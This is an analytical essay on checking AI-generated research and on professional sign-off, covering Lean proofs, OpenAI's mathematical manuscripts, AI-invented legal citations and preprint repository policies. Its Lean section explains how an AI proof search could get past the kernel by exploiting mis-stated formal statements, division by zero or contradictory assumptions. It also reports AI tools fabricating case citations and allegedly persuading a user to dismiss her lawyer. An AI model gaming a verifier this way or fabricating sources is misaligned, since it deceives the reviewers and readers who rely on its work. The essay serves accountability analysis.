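The organisers also had two AI judges compare 202 of the agents' papers with similar preprints by humans, without telling the judges which were which. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of ten.

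| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Times Higher Education describes the novelty and significance ratings as text-based, and the same judges scored rigour. The agents' rigour score of 9.02 may therefore mainly reflect how thoroughly they described their experiments. A repository that screened papers with such judges would tend to favour the agents' papers over the human ones, even though, according to the trial's report, agents overlooked coding errors when they relied on text.

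Humans had only a small lead on novelty in these scores, but the organisers also found that 89 percent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 percent of the agents' papers. Rerunning code doesn't test novelty, because it would confirm the results of a small variation on an old benchmark as readily as those of an important discovery.

### What Lean guarantees

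Mathematics allows a stronger check than any other field. Authors can write a proof in the formal language Lean, whose kernel, a small part of the software, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the assumptions, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or add their own axioms, but Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a repository can detect both automatically.

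Checking proofs in Lean solves the problem of repeated attempts, which can get a bad paper past a text-based check by luck. A false statement has no valid proof, so Lean will reject every attempt to prove one unless Lean itself has a fault. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, therefore propose formal proofs as a way to use language models in mathematics despite their unreliability.

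An ordinary written proof doesn't have this protection. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Even a statement that looks familiar can mean something different in Lean.

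The equation x² − 2y² = 0 has no solution in positive whole numbers, because a solution would make x/y equal to the square root of 2, which no fraction can equal. But if someone enters the equation in Lean using its natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero because there are no negative natural numbers. Lean then evaluates 1 − 2 as 0, so x = y = 1 counts as a solution.

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so x = 1 and y = 1 satisfy x² − 2y² = 0. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that the equation has a solution, and a careless reader might conclude that the square root of 2 is a fraction. Writing the equation as x² = 2y², or using integers instead of natural numbers, restores the usual meaning.

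Division by zero can cause a similar problem, because Lean's standard library defines the result as 0 for ordinary numbers. So can contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. An AI system that searches for any proof the kernel will accept may well find one that depends on such a gap.

Someone has to compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, although they must also check the definitions the statement uses. A second language model could do the comparison, but it might misread the statement in the same way as the first model did.

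### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

OpenAI tested these methods on a large scale on October 6, 2026, when it published on GitHub 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Techno-Science reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean formalisation.

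OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. The changes covered proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

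Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers after experts spotted a significant error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit. It also reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, the company had posted about half of the results without fully verifying them.

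The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release. The final error rate was still unknown, because mathematicians had barely begun to read the papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

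Checking those results by hand would take far longer than producing them did. If each family has one main result, about 216 have no formal proof. OpenAI estimates that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, or roughly 650 hours for all 216. Assuming an expert needed 40 hours to check each one, the total would be more than 8,600 hours, and some papers would surely need longer than 40.

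A repository could reduce this burden by posting the formalised results first and asking for Lean proofs of the rest. The model formalised every argument in Lean for an earlier, smaller set, the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Even so, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them, a problem that Lean's proof checking can't detect.

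### When the proof and the paper differ

A Lean proof can also establish a theorem without supporting the argument in the accompanying paper. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company published the solution with a formal proof in September 2026.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who only wants to use the theorem can therefore probably rely on the code. But a repository that labelled the paper "verified" would mislead anyone who wanted to learn from its argument, because nobody had formally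 checked it.

In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists. OpenAI described this as part of another Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a $1 million award. It left the 1,147-page manuscript with a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

After the committee published the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University's mathematics department argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's claim was extremely misleading. The official problem description explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Woit is a fierce critic of the project, but anyone can compare the Lean statement with the exclusion he quotes.

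Woit can be right even if the code has no errors, because his objection concerns how the theorem relates to the prize problem, and the kernel doesn't check that relation. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he describes the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills material as mainly checks that the formal version matches the claims in ordinary language. Those checks are necessary, but they can't show that the claims answer the question OpenAI said they answered.

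### Understanding

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told RMF24, a Polish news outlet, that people need to understand a mathematical argument as well as know that it's correct, and that AI-written papers sometimes explain it very badly. He also said that nobody can look through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the most valuable ones.

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that releasing discoveries in bulk without context or explanation could harm the whole field. Woit called OpenAI's October release a "slopocalypse". According to L'Express, he would use the word even if every proof were correct, because many experts would still have to spend months checking them.

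Woit's point about the workload applies much less to results with a faithful Lean statement, since experts don't have to check each step of the proof. Buzzard and Tao's concern still applies, because a correct proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians few ideas for further work.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in a piece that appears in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague had tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that a journal editor would have thrown it straight in the bin. arXiv's moderation standard is whether an editor would send a paper to a referee, so a correct paper of this kind could fail it.

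The quality of the writing varied. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, and a repository could present them that way instead of refusing them.

The website Hexagon already collects what RMF24 calls "pre-preprints", AI-generated papers that mathematicians still need to verify and understand. It asks contributors to believe in good faith that their work is correct and to make an honest effort to cite earlier research. Such a site is useful now that arXiv limits submitters to two new papers a month. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to upload OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

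A good-faith rule works better in mathematics than it would in most fields, because readers have the entire argument and can look for mistakes themselves or use a model to formalise it.

### Laboratory, clinical and field data

A laboratory, clinical or field study depends on events outside the paper and its files. Software can rerun the statistics of a drug trial, but it can't give the drug to the same patients again. A measurement of last spring's flood is even harder to repeat because the flood is over. Dietterich's question about how a site can confirm that research is real is hardest to answer for these studies.

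Scientists can sometimes repeat a laboratory experiment, but this may take months and require the same cells, chemicals or equipment. A failed repetition also doesn't show that the original result was fabricated, because the second team may have used slightly different materials or the first result may have been a fluke.

Machines can still find inconsistencies, such as a number of patients that changes from table to table, supposedly different images that are copies, or dates in an instrument's files that don't match those in the paper. Careless fraud often contains at least one of these. But an author can avoid them by having a language model produce all the files together.

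Records are more useful when someone other than the author holds them. A trial registry can show that researchers described their plan before they reported results, and a sequencing centre may have a log of the samples it received. A forger would have to deceive those organisations as well as the repository. The biologist Prachee Avasthi has proposed favouring papers with traceable data, which would reward authors who can link to such records.

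A trial registry entry shows that someone planned a study, but not that anyone enrolled 60 patients. Hospitals can't publish full patient records without violating patients' privacy, so an automated reviewer may have less evidence to check in medicine, where a false result can do the most harm.

The experiments with AI-run science provide little evidence about these fields. The alphaXiv trial covered only computational research. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference where AI systems wrote and reviewed the papers. Most of its studies were also computational, co-organiser James Zou told Nature, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I.* These results can't show how well an automated gate would screen a repository such as bioRxiv, where much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

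Rerunning the analysis of the memory trial with 60 volunteers would confirm the averages and p-values. To find out whether the trial took place, the repository would have to ask the university whether its ethics committee had approved the study and whether anyone there had met the volunteers.

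## Why law, medicine, engineering and auditing require a person's signature

A university official who answered those questions falsely could lose her job, which is one reason to believe her answers. Several professions create this kind of risk in advance by requiring sign-off, which means a decision takes effect only after a named person approves it. The person who signs must explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Authors already answer for the preprints they upload, but nobody at an AI-only repository signs for the decision to post one.

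### Court filings

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer on a federal civil case to sign his or her own name on each paper the lawyers file. People without a lawyer must sign their own papers. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly signs it.

By filing the paper, the signer certifies that it has a proper purpose, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. The signer must believe this after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, a state version of the rule, uses the same phrase. A lawyer who researches a question properly and still gets the law wrong hasn't broken the rule.

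Courts have penalised lawyers for citing cases without looking them up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the best-known example, from 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide with AI-invented material by November 2026.

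Penalties vary widely. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a Brooklyn judge found that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by citing an invented case, but imposed no sanction because the rule leaves sanctions to the court's discretion. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that the lawyer had already received a warning.

A lawyer in a New York trademark case put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases didn't exist. He then cited more invented cases while trying to explain the first ones. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

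In March 2026, a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (Judge Bush, 2026). Their briefs contained more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact. The court also ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs, and referred them for possible discipline. It relied on the rule for frivolous appeals and its own inherent powers rather than Rule 11, which covers trial courts.

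Courts can also take away the right to practise. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for citing four invented cases, being dishonest about them, and committing other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

### Prescriptions

Only a licensed prescriber can sign a prescription. This is usually a doctor or dentist, and in many places it can be a nurse practitioner. By signing, the prescriber commits to the judgement that the drug suits this patient. Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors that they are responsible for every prescription they sign, including repeat prescriptions for drugs that a colleague first prescribed.

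A patient can sue a doctor for a careless judgement, but she has to show that the care fell below what a competent professional would have given and that this caused her harm. An insurer or employer usually pays the damages, but the medical board can restrict or revoke the doctor's own licence.

A doctor is still responsible for a dose that software suggested. A court would ask whether a competent doctor would have followed the suggestion for a patient with that history, so a doctor who approves the dose without reading the patient's notes takes a considerable risk.

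### Engineering drawings

In the United States, a professional engineer signs and seals drawings for structures such as bridges and large buildings. State boards license these engineers, typically after a degree, several years of supervised work and two exams. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which means directly controlling and personally supervising it. An engineer who looks over a stranger's finished drawing and stamps it commits misconduct, even if the drawing is sound.

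This goes further than Rule 11, which lets a lawyer sign a brief someone else wrote if the lawyer has checked it. Many engineering mistakes are hard to find in the final drawing because they come from assumptions about loads or soil made months earlier.

The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City killed 114 people. A change during construction to the steel rods holding up the walkways roughly doubled the load on one set of connections. The engineering firm approved the change without calculating whether those connections could carry the load. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. Gillum argued that he had relied on others, but an appeals court upheld the decision.

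### Company audits

In an audit report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. In Britain, the partner who led the audit signs the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the United States, the firm signs, but since 2017 it has had to name the partner in a public filing.

Under British law, signing an audit report doesn't add to a partner's civil liability, so the signature isn't meant to determine who pays damages. It does make the partner easier to discipline. After the construction company Carillion collapsed, Britain's audit regulator fined the accounting firm KPMG £21 million for its audits. It fined the partner £350,000, but also excluded him from his professional body for ten years.

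Studies of auditing also provide some evidence on whether a personal signature improves the work. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found signs of better audits in Britain after the requirement began, along with higher fees. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found little sign of improvement when American firms had to name the partner in a filing. Signing may make auditors more careful than being named does, but the British rule took effect just after the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful.

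### What sign-off achieves

In these professions, a signature identifies who pays for errors, lets a licensing body exclude careless people, gives the signer a reason to check the work, and gives an injured person someone who must answer for the harm. A company or an insurer could take over some of these functions.

| Function | Could a company do it? | Could an insurer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify who pays | Yes, often better than a person | Yes, up to the policy limit |
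| Exclude the careless | Partly, if a regulator can stop it operating | Partly, by refusing cover |
| Give a reason to check | Yes for the whole system, less so for each case | Partly, through premiums and conditions |
| Answer to the injured | Partly, through a representative | Hardly at all |

Payment is the easiest to transfer. An injured client can sue whoever signed, but the signer may have no money. The suspended Ohio lawyer owed more than $647,000 in judgments and penalties and had paid none of it, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026). A large company or its insurer could have paid.

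Exclusion is harder to transfer because a licence belongs to a person. If a regulator closes a company, its managers can start another, but a struck-off doctor can't practise under a new name. Insurers can exclude someone only where the law or that person's clients require cover. Licensing also can't exclude people who never needed a licence. Hicks notes that most of the court decisions about AI-invented material involve people representing themselves, and a court can fine them but has no licence to take away.

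A signature gives someone a reason to check only if carelessness costs more than checking. Let p be the chance that an unchecked brief contains an invented citation, d the chance that someone finds it, S the cost to the signer if they do, and C the cost of checking. A purely self-interested lawyer will check only if

p × d × S > C

Suppose a brief has 60 citations and each takes five minutes to look up. At $300 an hour, checking them all costs $1,500. If there is a 10 percent chance that an unchecked brief contains a false citation and a 50 percent chance that the error is caught, the penalty would have to exceed $30,000 to make checking worth the money. A $15,000 fine would not be enough by itself, though the threat of losing a licence would be. If software cut the work to one hour, a penalty above $6,000 would be enough. These numbers are made up, but they suggest that cheaper checks can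 work as well as larger fines.

The record in court fits this fairly well. Judge Bush wrote that smaller fines had plainly been inadequate, given the steady stream of new cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at about 712 in December 2025, less than a third of the figure eleven months later. The number of new cases has since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. If he is right, sanctions account for little of the decline. He may also still find more cases from recent months, which would make the decline smaller.

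Answering to the people harmed is the hardest function to hand to an organisation. In the Tennessee case, the judges ordered the lawyers to explain who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers refused, which made their punishment worse. An insurer can settle a claim without explaining anything. A company can send an employee to answer questions like the judges', but if software made the decision, the employee may know only how the system usually works.

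### Whether the person or the firm should answer

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered whether a law firm could be penalized for papers that one of its lawyers had signed. The lawyer had alleged a forgery without investigating it properly, and a lower court had made his firm pay part of the penalty. At the time, Rule 11 allowed sanctions against "the person who signed".

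Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, held that this meant only the individual lawyer. He accepted that a firm would usually have more money to compensate the other side. But he thought the rule was meant to impress on the signer a personal duty that he couldn't delegate, and that a lawyer would take more care if he knew the whole penalty would fall on him.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He agreed that a court needs one person who can answer questions about a paper, perhaps years after it was filed. But he saw no reason why the firm shouldn't also be liable, since a firm that might have to pay would supervise its lawyers more closely.

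The rule has since moved towards Marshall's view. A 1993 amendment made the firm jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances, and a Minnesota rule published by the state legislature has the same provision. Recent AI cases show why a firm's controls matter. In Alabama, a judge criticised a law firm that paid for AI tools and encouraged its lawyers to use them but couldn't explain how it had enforced any policy on responsible use. *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, has extracts from the ruling.

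An Illinois court fined a firm $50,000 and the lawyer who drafted the faulty passage $10,000. She had known that other partners would review her work, but the lead lawyer told the court that he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review, as Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports. The firm's fine gave it more reason to fix this gap, and the drafter's fine may have kept individual lawyers from expecting someone else to pay.

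### Diagnosis without a doctor's sign-off

Medicine has an important exception to personal sign-off. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. Its maker, IDx (2018), described it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA had allowed on the market.

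Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes and upload the images. If the quality is good enough, the software reports either that it found more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it didn't and the patient should be tested again in a year. No eye specialist has to interpret the images, according to University of Iowa Health Care's *UI-developed technology diagnoses leading cause of blindness*, which describes the first clinical use in June 2018.

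The maker took on much of the liability that a doctor would otherwise have accepted by signing. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that whoever creates an autonomous system should be liable for its diagnoses, and the company has said that it accepts this liability and carries malpractice insurance. According to slides hosted by CalTRC (2024), a Californian telehealth centre, clinicians are likewise liable for decisions they make with AI assistance, while the system's creator is liable when the computer decides. The American Medical Association adopted a similar policy in 2019.

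The task is narrow enough for a company to make this promise at a predictable cost. One version, described in an FDA summary republished by Innolitics (2022), is for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it uses one model of camera. In a test with data from 850 people, it detected 87.69 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.07 percent of the others. If 200 out of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would miss about 25 of them and send about 79 others to a specialist unnecessarily, and an insurer can estimate the cost of those errors.

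The errors are also easier to accept because the alternative is often no examination. About half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, according to an FDA official cited in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. If the software wrongly refers a patient, a specialist can correct the mistake, but a patient it wrongly clears may wait a year for another examination.

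All four functions of sign-off remain in some form. The maker pays, the FDA can withdraw its authorisation, and the threat of lawsuits gives the maker a reason to test the software. The maker must also answer for a wrong result, though it may be unable to explain why the software misread one image. A clinician is still responsible for using the device on suitable patients and acting on the result, so the exception covers only the diagnosis.

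In 2026 such systems still played a small role in medicine. The FDA has authorised competitors from Eyenuk and AEYE Health for the same disease, and Digital Diagnostics, as IDx is now called, listed a 2025 news item about Banner Health, an American hospital group, using AI to test for vision loss. But most FDA-authorised AI devices assist a clinician, who makes the final decision.

Utah extended the idea to prescriptions in January 2026, when it announced a pilot that lets Doctronic's AI system renew some routine prescriptions. Doctors review an initial batch in each class of drug, after which the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system. The task is again narrow, because a prescriber has already decided that the patient should take the drug.

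Companies don't always accept liability for what their AI does. An insurer sued OpenAI in 2026 for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a settled disability claim (Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). If the company hasn't agreed to accept liability, an injured person may first have to spend years establishing whether it is responsible.

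### European rules on automated decisions

European law protects human involvement in some decisions even where no profession requires a signature. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example.

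An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicitly consented to by the person affected. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let that person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 22 therefore often allows human review to come after an automated decision.

A decision still counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person merely passes on the machine's answer. European data protection regulators have said that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding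 whether to grant a loan.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it. The article generally doesn't require them to approve each decision. But for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

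Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk AI now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article specifies who compensates an injured person, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for certain harms caused by defective products, including software. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

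### Approval without scrutiny

The main objection to relying on human approval is that people often approve a machine's output without examining it, and then take the blame when it is wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

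One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel made a valve appear closed when it was stuck open, and investigators at first put much of the blame on the operators. Requiring an operator to sign each decision would have made it clearer whom to blame without giving anyone better information about the valve.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly corrects it.

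Experiments suggest that wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even qualified people who can see the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans along with ratings they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. The less experienced groups did much worse with wrong suggestions.

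Institutions can make scrutiny almost impossible. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. But at anything close to that speed, a doctor can't read the patient's file before denying a request.

Signers with plenty of time also fail to check what they sign. In a Georgia murder case, a prosecutor drafted most of an order for the trial judge, including citations to cases that didn't exist, and the judge issued it. The state's Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it, but only encouraged trial judges to review such drafts carefully, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.’s Office* (2026). In a New York case, a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had neither written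 nor reviewed (Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026)). One brief in that case still contained a line announcing a revised and more coherent version.

Elish's argument fits these legal cases less well than it fits the nuclear plant. A lawyer or judge can look up a citation in a few minutes, so it seems fair to blame one who doesn't. An operator with a misleading display, or a reviewer with one second per case, has no such chance to check. Courts can consider how much chance a person had. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented citations, but fined only two of them. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for the errors anyway (Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

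### Making the signer check

Defenders of sign-off reply that an organisation can design the process to make careless signing difficult. Asking the signer to promise more is the weakest method. One New York lawyer swore that she manually compares her citations with legal databases. The judge called this obviously false, since any manual check would have exposed the invented cases, and fined her $2,500 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026)).

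Asking for evidence of the check works better. After finding problems, the appeals court in the Tennessee case demanded a copy of every case the lawyers had cited, with the quoted passages highlighted. A court could ask for the same bundle with every brief. An invented case would be missing from the bundle, and a lawyer who had to highlight a quotation would at least find out whether it existed.

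Software can do part of this work if it consults real records. Hicks describes free tools that compare citations with court databases. Asking another language model is less reliable, as the lawyer who used three rounds of AI review found. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which even legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering made things up 17 to 33 percent of the time. The signer still has to read the cases, because lawyers can misrepresent real ones, as the suspended Ohio lawyer did with seven.

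Where the signer's own judgement matters, changing the order of work can help. For example, a radiologist could record her rating before seeing the software's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this sort, such as making people decide first or wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply explaining its suggestions, but people liked the most effective designs least. An employer who wants quick approvals and satisfied staff would be tempted to switch them off.

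An organisation can also test whether people are checking by planting known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Someone who approves everything will miss every planted error. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them has only about a one in ten million chance of missing ten in a row, so even a short test can identify people who never check.

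Careful checking uses up much of the time that automation saves. Spending ten minutes on each of 2,000 decisions a month takes 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to show that their proposed form of oversight works in practice. An agency that had only a few seconds for each decision would probably fail that test and have to hire more people, automate less or stop presenting the signature as a safeguard.

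## Whether the same conditions hold for preprints

A preprint can carry two signatures, one from the author to vouch for the work and one from the repository to approve posting it. A repository can require either without the other, though people who argue about AI-only repositories often treat them as the same thing.

Lawyers, prescribers and engineers sign for work that they did, controlled or adopted as their own, much as an author does. The court clerk who accepts a brief doesn't vouch for its citations. Of the professions compared here, only auditors sign for work that other people prepared. The comparison is therefore a good argument for requiring a responsible author, but a weaker one for requiring a person to approve each posting.

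### Which signatures repositories keep

openRxiv, the organisation that runs bioRxiv and medRxiv, keeps both. It set out eight principles on October 20, 2026 in openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026). Every author must be a verifiable human being, affiliated with an organisation that openRxiv can contact about alleged fraud or misconduct. Authors may use AI, but they must shape and review the work, stand behind it and contribute to interpreting the results. Staff make every decision about posting, and automated tools can inform a decision but not settle it alone.

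The affiliation rule makes an author's signature more credible, because a university can inspect laboratory records and dismiss someone who fabricated a trial. It also excludes independent researchers, however good their work.

openRxiv describes the principles as its current thinking and doesn't reject other approaches. It also acknowledges that its servers haven't yet had the flood of papers that other archives have. In 2023 bioRxiv and medRxiv together received about 4,000 submissions a month, according to Sever (2023), in *Responsible Stewardship of Preprints*, a set of slides for the US government's biosecurity advisers. arXiv received ten times as many in September 2026, so openRxiv's promise of human decisions has not faced the same pressure.

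SocArXiv, a repository for social science, also requires both a human author and a human moderator. Under its *AI Policy* (2026), moderators check that the author is a human with a consistent identity, and they make their own assessments, which they "do not defer to automated systems". They reject papers to which a person contributed nothing but prompts, and they don't let authors use generated text verbatim. This resembles the engineers' rule of responsible charge, since an author can't just look over a finished paper and sign it.

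GenRxiv, an archive founded in 2026 for AI-generated research, demands less of authors but still requires a human author. Each author must have an ORCID iD, a free identifier that researchers register for themselves, and must affirm that they have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy. Authors don't have to disclose what AI did, and the site suggests a prompt for having an agent prepare the manuscript. This policy is closer to Rule 11, which lets a lawyer sign a brief that someone else wrote. GenRxiv invites volunteers to help review submissions, but it's unclear from its home page whether a volunteer has to approve each paper.

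AIxiv keeps only the author's signature. It holds authors responsible for their submissions and describes no human approval before posting.

aiXiv and AiraXiv may keep neither. Zhang and colleagues list AI authorship and automated review together among aiXiv's features, and Pan and colleagues want AI systems to take part in AiraXiv as both authors and readers. If an agent submits a paper and software admits it, possibly no person has read it.

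Someone still holds the account, and AiraXiv's *Terms of Use* (2026) make users responsible for what they publish and forbid fabricated research. But the terms don't require a person to have checked the paper, and AiraXiv disclaims liability for indirect damage from relying on its outputs. By contrast, when the maker of IDx-DR removed the doctor's signature from a diagnosis, it accepted the liability itself.

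| Repository | Who vouches for the paper | Who approves posting |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | Human authors with an affiliation | Staff |
| arXiv | Human authors | Moderators |
| SocArXiv | Human authors with a consistent identity | Moderators |
| GenRxiv | Human authors with an ORCID iD | Unclear |
| AIxiv | Authors | Nobody, as far as the site describes |
| aiXiv | A person, or possibly nobody | Five AI models |
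| AiraXiv | A person, or possibly nobody | An automated safety screen |

### arXiv's one-year ban

An author's signature means little unless there are consequences for not doing what the author signed for. On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced arXiv's penalty for authors who plainly hadn't checked what a language model wrote for them. 404 Media quotes his reasoning that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper".

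Dietterich's examples of sufficient evidence include invented references and leftover comments from the model, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. According to daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report, a moderator flags the paper, the subject section's chair confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal.

Dietterich said that after a one-year ban, authors could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder practice to CERN Courier, saying that the requirement depends on the reason for the suspension and that arXiv typically lifts it after three such papers.

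The ban applies to every author on the paper. In an article republished by ScienceAlert, Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, objects that this no longer suits how researchers work, because specialists each write their own part and trust their colleagues to do the same. Dozens of researchers could be banned over one colleague's invented reference. He also points out that arXiv has no equivalent ban for discredited theories or illogical arguments.

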